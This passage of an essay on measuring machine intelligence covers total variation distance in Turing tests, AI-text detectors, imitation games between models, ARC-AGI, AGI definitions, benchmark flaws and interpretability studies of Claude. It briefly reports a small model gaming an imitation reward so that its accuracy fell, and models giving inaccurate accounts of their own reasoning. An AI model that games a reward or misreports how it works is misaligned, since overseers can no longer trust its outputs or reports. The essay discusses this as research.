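Statisticians measure how far apart two sources are, whoever is looking, with total variation distance, or TV. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains it with two imaginary lotteries, one that draws texts as humans write them and one that draws texts as a machine does. Let H(x) be the probability that the human lottery produces a particular text x, and M(x) the probability that the machine lottery does. Then

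TV = ½ × the sum, over all possible texts, of |H(x) − M(x)|.

TV is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose an interrogator asks about the witness's weekend, and only three replies are possible. The figures are invented.

| Reply | Human | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good, u?" | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| "Not bad, thanks." | 40% | 40% | 0 |
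| "It was lovely, thank you!" | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 0.4, so TV is 0.2.

An observer who knows this table sees one reply, which is equally likely to have come from the human or the machine. She should answer "human" to the first reply and "machine" to the third, and toss a coin for the second. If the witness is human, she is right 60% of the time, with 40% coming from the first reply and 20% from the second. If the witness is the machine, she is also right 60% of the time.

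The same reasoning works for any two sources. For each text, the best observer names the source more likely to produce it, which contributes half of the larger of H(x) and M(x) to her chance of being right. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Over all texts, the averages add up to 1 and the half-gaps add up to TV, so

highest possible accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV) = ½ + TV/2.

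No observer can be right more than 60% of the time in the weekend example, but it is easy to do worse. An observer who thinks that people are polite and machines are curt will get the first and third replies backwards and be right only 40% of the time.

In Jones and Bergen's short games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time, so the two witnesses' messages must have differed in some way that affected the verdicts. Strictly speaking, the best-known pass by a language model shows that interrogators could tell the witnesses apart but were wrong about which was which.

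Identical witnesses would produce a win rate of exactly 50%, but so would an interrogator who ignores the replies and tosses a coin. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, explains why an observer's success is more informative than failure. If an observer is right with probability *a* at even odds, TV must be at least 2*a* − 1. Accuracy of 75% therefore proves that TV is at least 0.5, while accuracy of 50% proves only that it is at least 0, which is always true.

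### Whose writing, and which questions?

There is no single total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. As Schnell points out, a schoolchild in an exam does not write like a novelist on a fifteenth draft, and a model's output varies with its prompt. He describes an experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as machine-written. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 12%. The detectors were responding at least partly to how predictable the wording was, which is a real property of a text but a poor guide to who wrote it.

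The interrogator's questions also matter, because an interrogator can choose what to ask, whereas a detector must judge the essay it is given. If the weekend question has a TV of 0.2, a string of nonsense words might have a much larger one. For a game of fixed length, Schnell considers the largest TV that any questioning strategy could achieve, including strategies that choose each question based on earlier answers. Small talk produces a much smaller TV than that, so when interrogators who rely on it fail, we learn little about what a better strategy would find.

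Even a small difference becomes easy to detect with enough samples. In the weekend example, the observer could see several independent replies from the same source and count whether "good, u?" or "It was lovely, thank you!" comes up more often. She would then identify the source correctly about 80% of the time with 10 replies, 91% with 25 and more than 99% with 100. Shieber borrowed this effect of repetition from interactive proofs.

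Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, worked out that the number of samples needed to tell two sources apart grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV means collecting about four times as many. With a TV of 0.1, the best possible observer is right only 55% of the time about a single social media post, but could be nearly certain about an account with enough posts. Messages in a conversation are not independent, since a witness who starts out cheerful will probably stay cheerful, so an interrogator learns less from each extra message. Still, a typical short game had only eight messages, and a machine that goes undetected in such a game may be detected in a much longer one.

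### No clues, or clues that people missed?

A machine can pass because its texts are so like human ones that they contain little or no information about their source, or because the interrogator misses information that is there. Zhao and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. In a failure of encoding, the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human texts is close to zero. In a failure of readout, the interrogator's accuracy falls short of ½ + TV/2, the highest accuracy possible. A win rate can't separate the two, so Zhao and colleagues measured the information in the texts and the performance of 3,824 human interrogators separately.

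The texts came from the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story about something such as a lie or a misunderstanding and explain in writing what a character is thinking or doing. Zhao and colleagues used answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to eight stories, and had not told the models to imitate people. They kept only answers with full marks, so nobody could spot the machine by its mistakes. This left 119 pairs of one human and one GPT-4 answer, and 120 pairs with GPT-5.

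Each person judged a single pair. Half of them had to pick out the machine's answer and half the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as interrogators, each judging the pairs that included answers from its own generation.

To find out how much information the answers contained, the researchers trained a simple classifier on twelve features, such as length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition. It separated human from GPT-4 answers with 98.3% accuracy and human from GPT-5 answers with 92.5%. The classifier compared pairs of answers, which is easier than judging one alone, so we should expect lower accuracy on a single text. By Garland's rule, the TV between GPT-5 pairs with the human first and those with the machine first is at least 2 × 0.925 − 1, or 0.85. GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones than GPT-4's, but they still contained plenty of information that could distinguish them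 from human answers.

For the interrogators, Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ ("d-prime"), a score that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one response. When the task is to find the machine, the hit rate is how often interrogators answer "first" when the machine's text does come first. The false-alarm rate is how often they answer "first" when it comes second. Someone who always answers "first" has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, and has detected nothing. The score is

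d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(65%) is about 0.385 and z(35%) is about −0.385, so those two rates give a d′ of 0.77. Guessing gives 0, and a negative score means that the interrogator tends to get things backwards.

| Interrogator | Machine answers by | d′ when picking the machine | d′ when picking the human |
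|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

For a judge with no bias towards either position, a d′ of 0.77 means being right about 65% of the time, and a d′ of 0.27 means being right about 55% of the time. People therefore did better than chance even against GPT-5, but far worse than the classifier. GPT-5's scores correspond to about 85%, but its real accuracy may have been nearer 90%, because the researchers calculated each d′ from only four judgements in each order and used a standard correction that stops any score from rising above about 2.6.

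People relied partly on an outdated clue, the length of the answers. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than humans did, and interrogators rightly took length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were no longer than human ones, and denser punctuation and fewer typing errors now distinguished it from humans, but people still gave length a good deal of weight. Frequent chatbot users avoided this mistake when they had to pick the machine. As an interrogator, GPT-4 correctly associated long answers with machines when looking for the machine, but associated them with humans when looking for the human.

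Finding the machine and finding the human are logically the same task, since each pair contained one of each. Yet people did much better against GPT-5 when they were asked to find the machine. Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators to find the human, so the wording of the instruction may have helped the models they tested.

GPT-5 was worse than people at explaining its own choices. It named many of the features that influenced it but often got the direction of their effect wrong. For example, it reported that greater detail suggested a machine, although greater detail made it more likely to choose "human".

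These were short written answers, not live conversation, and a model trying to pass might have changed its punctuation. But the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games also contained clues that people missed, since a commercial detector was much better than the interrogators at identifying the model given the persona prompt.

Results for other kinds of language are mixed. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine models imitate particular users' social media replies. Even after the researchers tuned the models' output, a classifier identified it with 70–80% accuracy, so TV is at least 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the models were small, and the best models might do better. In spoken dialogue, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' result. People classified 73% of dialogues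 correctly, while nine AI judges averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. Machines are therefore not always better than people at this task, and a machine's failure to tell AI from human proves no more than a person's failure does.

### What equivalent behaviour would leave open

So a machine can pass the test with human interrogators without behaving as people do. Even if a machine did behave as people do, and TV was zero for every question anyone could ask, Block's objection would still stand, because TV compares only the texts, and a table of Aunt Bertha's replies could match hers exactly.

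A large TV needn't indicate a difference in intelligence either, because TV includes every difference between two sources. All the answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had earned full marks for understanding the story, but a classifier could still separate them by their commas and typing errors.

### Machines that imitate one another

If people are unreliable interrogators, one option is to do without them. In May 2026, Mitropolsky and colleagues proposed a generalised Turing test that any two interactive agents, A and B, can play. B, the interrogator, questions a hidden agent that is equally likely to be another copy of B or A pretending to be B. A passes against B, written A ≥ B, if B is right no more than ½ + ε of the time, where ε is a small margin fixed beforehand. The idea is that an agent with all of B's abilities should be able to imitate B, while a weaker one should be detectable.

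They ran 2,160 games among nine language models and scored each model on how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly. The resulting order matched the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranks models by their results on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), except that two pairs of neighbours swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in both rankings and Ministral 8B came last. This is impressive for a method with no question set of its own, but the models ranged from a small one that runs on a laptop to some of the best then available. Many demanding tasks would put such a varied group in roughly the same order.

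The individual games are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 recognised another copy of itself in only 7 of 39 games, because it rejected nearly everyone. Ministral 8B recognised itself in all 25 games, but it also accepted Qwen3 32B's imitation in 23 of 25. Both tendencies bring an interrogator's accuracy close to 50%, so other models can pass, or nearly pass, against these two without imitating them well. This is another failure of readout, with machines as the interrogators. The comparisons are also inconsistent. If A ≥ B and B ≥ C, we would expect A ≥ C, but with ε at zero this held just under 60% of the time.

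The models often asked one another about their identity, habits and manner, and only about 7% of games included substantive questions and none of this kind. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore style and identity and set a substantive problem, it caught Qwen3 32B in only 7 of 25 games, down from 24. Claude had evidently been recognising this much weaker model more by its manner than by its lack of ability. Telling Claude to choose hard problems raised the figure to 15.

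Mitropolsky and colleagues also describe a case in which an agent fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. If every copy of B knows a password and asks for it, no other agent can pass without learning it. Letting A question a copy of B before the game solves this particular problem. They accept that agreement with benchmarks doesn't establish that their test measures general intelligence.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) provides better evidence that imitation can track ability. It used a version of the game to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The small model answered questions, and the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated how likely it was to have written each answer itself. Training rewarded the small model only for being mistaken for the stronger one, and never showed it a correct answer. On new questions, its accuracy rose from 58% to 70% in commonsense reasoning,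 from 56% to 69% in school mathematics, by 5 percentage points in programming, and by 12 in database queries.

The method worked because DeepSeek was more inclined to claim correct answers. When the researchers made a small change that turned a right answer into a wrong one, DeepSeek preferred the right version in at least 91% of comparisons. Adding an irrelevant opening line had much less effect.

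In one test with GPT-5 Mini as the judge, the small model got better at getting its mathematics answers mistaken for GPT-5 Mini's, but its measured accuracy fell by 23 points. It had begun writing its final answers in a format that the scoring program rejected. The reward did not discourage this, because GPT-5 Mini judged only whether the answer looked like its own.

Here, the imitator also gained ability because the model it imitated was much more capable and the questions had right answers that the judge could often recognise. Neither condition holds in a five-minute chat about a stranger's weekend.

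## Do other measures of intelligence avoid the game's faults?

Another way to judge a machine's intelligence is to measure what it can do. The four definitions discussed here take this approach, and none gives a machine credit for seeming human. Some define intelligence itself, and others define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. For each, we can ask what it measures, what it leaves out, and whether a machine could score well without being intelligent.

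### Reward in every possible environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. Almost any task fits this description. In chess, for example, the environment shows the board after each move and gives a reward for winning. Legg and Hutter turned the definition into a formula:

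Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
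- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ is the instruction to add everything up, and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think that intelligence includes preferring simple explanations. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58, which would be marked wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the breadth of the definition but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is reasonable, because an agent that does well in simple worlds may do badly in ours.

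Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, pressing the left of two buttons brings a reward. A 3-bit program describes this environment, so its weight is 1/8. The second environment is chess. Describing real chess takes a much longer program, but suppose it takes 10 bits, which gives a weight of 1/1,024. A chess program wins every game but never learns which button to press, while a simple learner soon finds the button but can't play chess.

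| Agent | Reward from the buttons | Reward from chess | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 1 | 0 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1,024 = 0.001 |
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/1,024 = 0.1 |

The learner scores about 100 times higher. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

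Nobody can calculate the real score, because there are infinitely many environments and finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that describes μ. You could try every shorter program in turn, but some would run for ever, and Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general method can tell which ones. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it. They concede that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

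The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with chess built in, a 2-bit program might describe the game, and the chess program would then score 0.25 and beat the learner. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes the length of any program by at most a small constant. But even a 20-bit difference in length changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

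The formula ignores computing time, so an agent can compute for as long as it likes before acting. It also gives almost no weight to any single complicated environment, such as a conversation in English, though a good general learner would add to its score in a great many of them.

Block's objection applies to this definition as much as to the imitation game, because the definition doesn't limit how the agent works inside. Total reward in each environment has a ceiling, so most of it must arrive within some finite time, and a finite look-up table could store good actions for that long. A big enough table could therefore come as close as you like to any agent's score. The definition's defenders can answer, as Shieber did, that no such table would fit in the universe.

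### Learning new skills quickly

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thought that measuring performance was the wrong approach, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns to do something new, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Two people who get the same mark in a Finnish exam aren't equally good at learning languages if one studied for a month and the other grew up speaking Finnish. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output.

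Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving them requires no language or facts from school, only basic ideas such as symmetry and the persistence of objects.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025, and the winner of that year's annual competition solved 24% of its private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's competition with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

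The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in small video games without instructions or a stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Leaving aside a cap on very fast solutions, the score for each level is

(moves a human needed / moves the AI needed)².

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so an AI that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

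A machine that scores 100% is better at these games than an average person. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The human standard for the number of moves in a level is roughly the median among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who failed.

The best models' scores rose from almost zero to the maximum in under nine months. The table gives their best scores on the semi-private games, which developers can't see. The standard setup lets a model keep only its own notes from one move to the next, while the provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning.

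| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A model's score depends heavily on the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at puzzle games after proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Letting the model keep its reasoning and compress long histories tripled its score. People who play a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so this setup is probably the fairer test of what a model can do. The standard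 setup is better for comparing models from different companies.

The software around a model can account for much of its score. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a program that researchers had built for a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the program. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got nearly full marks on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program and test that program against what happened in the game. As with the persona prompt in the imitation game, some of the credit belongs to the people who worked out what the model should do.

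The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that humans made. The program is a small look-up machine and learns nothing. The private games rule it out, just as unexpected questions rule out a memorised conversation.

A subtler danger is that developers train on millions of similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as bare numbers, it matched the numbers to colours in its reasoning just as ARC does, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. ARC-AGI-3's designers therefore made the private games unlike the public ones, so that practice helps less, though it can still help.

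On Chollet's definition, practice should count against a machine. But the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves within the game, not how much text and how many games a model trained on beforehand, or how long it computes before each move. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the earlier tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. So a perfect score shows that a model now learns these games in very few moves, but not that it learns efficiently in Chollet's full sense.

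The result is still impressive, because it would be hard to achieve from memory alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels and wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in July support this objection. The model scored poorly on the games but proved a famous conjecture, so either the games missed most of its ability or a system can prove such a conjecture without much intelligence. The first explanation is more plausible because changing two settings tripled the model's score on the games.

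### The abilities of a well-educated adult

Psychologists have spent a century sorting human mental abilities by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using this work. One exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis of most modern IQ tests, and gives each a weight of 10% in the total score.

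| Ability, each worth up to 10% | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
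| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. An interrogator in a five-minute game would not notice the memory deficit, because the whole conversation remains available to the model.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still earns 9 points for its speed. He doubts that anything unable to retain new information counts as generally intelligent. A machine with perfect scores on everything except memory storage would reach 90% even if it couldn't remember your name next week. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, so this machine wouldn't qualify, but people who quote the total would probably call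 it close to AGI.

The scale also measures likeness to humans, though a machine no longer has to hide that it is a machine. If French's islanders had replaced their radar screens with a list of ten things that seagulls do well, they would still have been testing for likeness to seagulls rather than for flight. A deaf mathematician could not get full marks for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The ten abilities come from studies of how people differ, so they may not be the best way to divide up a machine's abilities.

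A short test can serve as one of Dennett's quick probes of a person, because someone who solves unfamiliar puzzles quickly usually does well at many other things. A language model's abilities may not go together in this way, so the same test may predict less about a model. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by testing many narrow abilities separately, and by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions that developers could train on. But their score has a maximum. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so a later model could not score higher in the subject even if it solved every open problem.

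### Work and profit

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a fairly robust measure of usefulness, because a company that pays for its accounts will eventually find out if they contain errors, while an interrogator chatting for five minutes may not care much about being wrong.

The definition leaves out work that nobody pays for, such as raising your own children. The work it covers also changes as machines improve. If software takes over most translation, translation will become cheaper and make up a smaller share of economically valuable work. The charter also doesn't specify how to decide what "most" and "outperform" mean, so its definition isn't yet operational.

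OpenAI has since built a test, GDPval, that goes some way towards one. Professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The test closely resembles the imitation game, except that the judge decides which piece of work is better, so adding spelling mistakes would not help the machine. When GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for it. EconoTimes' October 2026 report on the scores therefore leaves open whether the model meets the charter's standard. A model could be good at unfamiliar puzzles but not at paid work, or the reverse.

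OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more definite test in their contracts, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms requiring a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel can settle a contract dispute, but its members still need some criterion for AGI.

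Profit is easy to measure, but it is very weak evidence of intelligence. Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in 2022 by selling oil. An AI system's profit also depends on how much competition it has and how much it costs to run, so a mediocre system could make more money than a brilliant one.

The charter's wording is better than a profit target, but narrow machines might still satisfy it. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and a modern combine harvester outperforms any of them at reaping. The phrase "highly autonomous" excludes the harvester, since it has traditionally needed a driver, but wouldn't exclude a large enough collection of self-running programs that could each do only one job. The definition was meant to avoid questions such as whether that collection would be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level" AI,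 and describe their own definition as being about the former.

### Why a high benchmark score can mislead

Definitions this broad are awkward to apply, so people mostly judge models by benchmarks. Benchmarks also have problems with construct validity, often simpler ones than the imitation game's. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. If one model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and another answers 82, chance could easily explain the difference, but a league table would still rank the second model higher.

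SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can become less useful. Researchers give models real programming problems and mark their code by running automatic tests. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI had announced in February that the benchmark was no longer useful. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

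Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell from a score alone how far it is wrong or in which direction. A problem can also have both faults. Suppose a test accepts only code that gives a function a particular name, but the problem's description never mentions that name. An able programmer would fail, so failure is no evidence of incompetence. A model that passed would probably have seen the answer and remembered it.

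A sound benchmark can also overstate what models can do. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and other researchers at Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

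Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a model has to be right on every try. A model with an independent 3% chance of slipping on each try would get five in a row right only 86% of the time. People slip too, so a model's consistency should be compared with that of people on the same questions. But a model that solves a problem and then fails a close variant may not have understood the problem, and a single try can't reveal this. A win rate in the imitation game has the same limitation, since it averages over games and doesn't show what would happen if the same interrogator came back with a similar question.

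These faults are easier to repair than the imitation game's. Researchers can write new questions, correct bad tests and require consistency without deciding how human a machine should seem. But the repairs don't last. Chen's 91.25% score on ARC-AGI-2 came less than two years after the test appeared, and the ARC Prize Foundation is already working on a replacement for ARC-AGI-3.

### Proofs that nobody could have memorised

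Open problems in mathematics avoid most of these faults because no answer exists to leak. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, went unproved until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge proved it, working with Anthropic's Claude. Faisal also mentions OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.

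The look-up machine cannot explain these results, because its programmers would have had to store the proof, and nobody had one. The results also do not depend on an interrogator's impressions, because a proof's validity does not depend on its author's writing style, and mathematicians can check each step without knowing who wrote it.

The machines could not have found their proofs by trying everything, because that would take far too long, as Newman remarked in 1952 about analysing every possible game of chess. If a proof takes 200 steps, with ten plausible options at each, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible proofs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that finds one must be able to pick out promising ideas, which is much of what mathematicians do when they think about a problem.

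Invented numbers show how strong this evidence could be. Suppose a thinking machine has a 1% chance of proving a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, and an unthinking one has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so a proof would raise your confidence that the machine thinks from 10% to about 99%. A failure would leave your confidence almost unchanged, because nearly all thinking beings would fail too. Someone who accepts Searle's argument about programs would reject these figures, because they believe a machine could find the proof without understanding it.

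Here too, it is unclear who did the thinking, since Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician who chooses the approach and spots the mistakes contributes far more than someone who writes a persona prompt, so we can't judge from the proof alone how much credit the model deserves. The cycle double cover conjecture is a clearer case because OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol itself with solving it, though people still chose the problem.

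A more serious limitation is that mathematics is only one subject. It is hard to deny that something that proves new theorems is thinking, unless you also require consciousness or a particular kind of inner process. But intelligence also requires breadth. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. Current models are far broader, since GPT-5.6 Sol also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, but we learn this from its other results because the proof alone doesn't show breadth.

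The imitation game would miss this ability. An interrogator who makes small talk would never have asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a witness who offered one in the summer of 2026 would have revealed at once that it was a machine. The four definitions do little better. Under universal intelligence, proving this theorem is one very complex environment among infinitely many, so it adds little to the score. ARC deliberately excludes specialised knowledge, and the scale of human abilities stops at the level of a well-educated adult. In economic terms, the proof is worth little more than the $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered for it.

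The ARC Prize Foundation hopes to test something closer to this ability with ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. Such tasks will be hard to write because the designers must be able to recognise a good answer that they haven't thought of. Mathematicians can do this by checking a proof, but few other subjects have such a reliable check.

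## What can evidence from inside a model add to its behaviour?

Block argued in 1981 that whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies. No machine at the time conversed well enough for anyone to check. Many now do, and researchers can observe some of what happens inside them as they answer.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity to work out how the model arrives at its outputs. It is needed because nobody wrote the methods that a language model uses. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a model develops its own strategies during training, and that these are encoded in the billions of calculations it performs for every word it writes. Its developers can read every number in the model and still not know how it does most things.

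### Tracing an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. A single artificial neuron in such a model may respond to several unrelated things, so they didn't interpret the neurons directly.

1. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features". A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas.
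2. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about the real model, because the substitute copies it imperfectly.
3. They went back to the real model, suppressed or boosted those features, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. A diagram of the model's internal steps included Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also had a shortcut that skipped Texas, which ran alongside the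 first route. Nobody could have learnt this from the answer alone, because both routes lead to "Austin".

Another experiment examined how the model writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. This suggests that the model, although it produces one word at a time, was not simply improvising until it needed a rhyme. When the researchers boosted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time, usually in a sentence that made sense. For example, a poem about rain continued, "And all the world is wet and green."

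The model also used an unusual method to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92, while another calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learnt to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. GPT-5's accounts of its own judgements were also partly inaccurate, and both cases are good reasons not to settle how a model works by asking it.

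The experiments show that a language model can work in these ways, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the tools may have failed to detect a plan.

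### Is it really planning?

Later researchers have looked for planned rhymes in other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. It divides planning into a forward stage, in which information about the rhyme appears by the end of the first line, and a backward stage, in which that information influences the words leading up to the rhyme. It found evidence of planning across this range of models, through mechanisms similar to Claude's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links the ability to model size.

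A researcher may be able to decode a coming rhyme from a model's activity even if the model does not use that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore separates two findings. The weaker is that a researcher can decode the rhyme much better from the model's activity at some point than from its activity elsewhere. The stronger, and the only one that shows the model uses the information, is that replacing the activity at that point with activity from a run aimed at a different rhyme redirects the model towards that rhyme.

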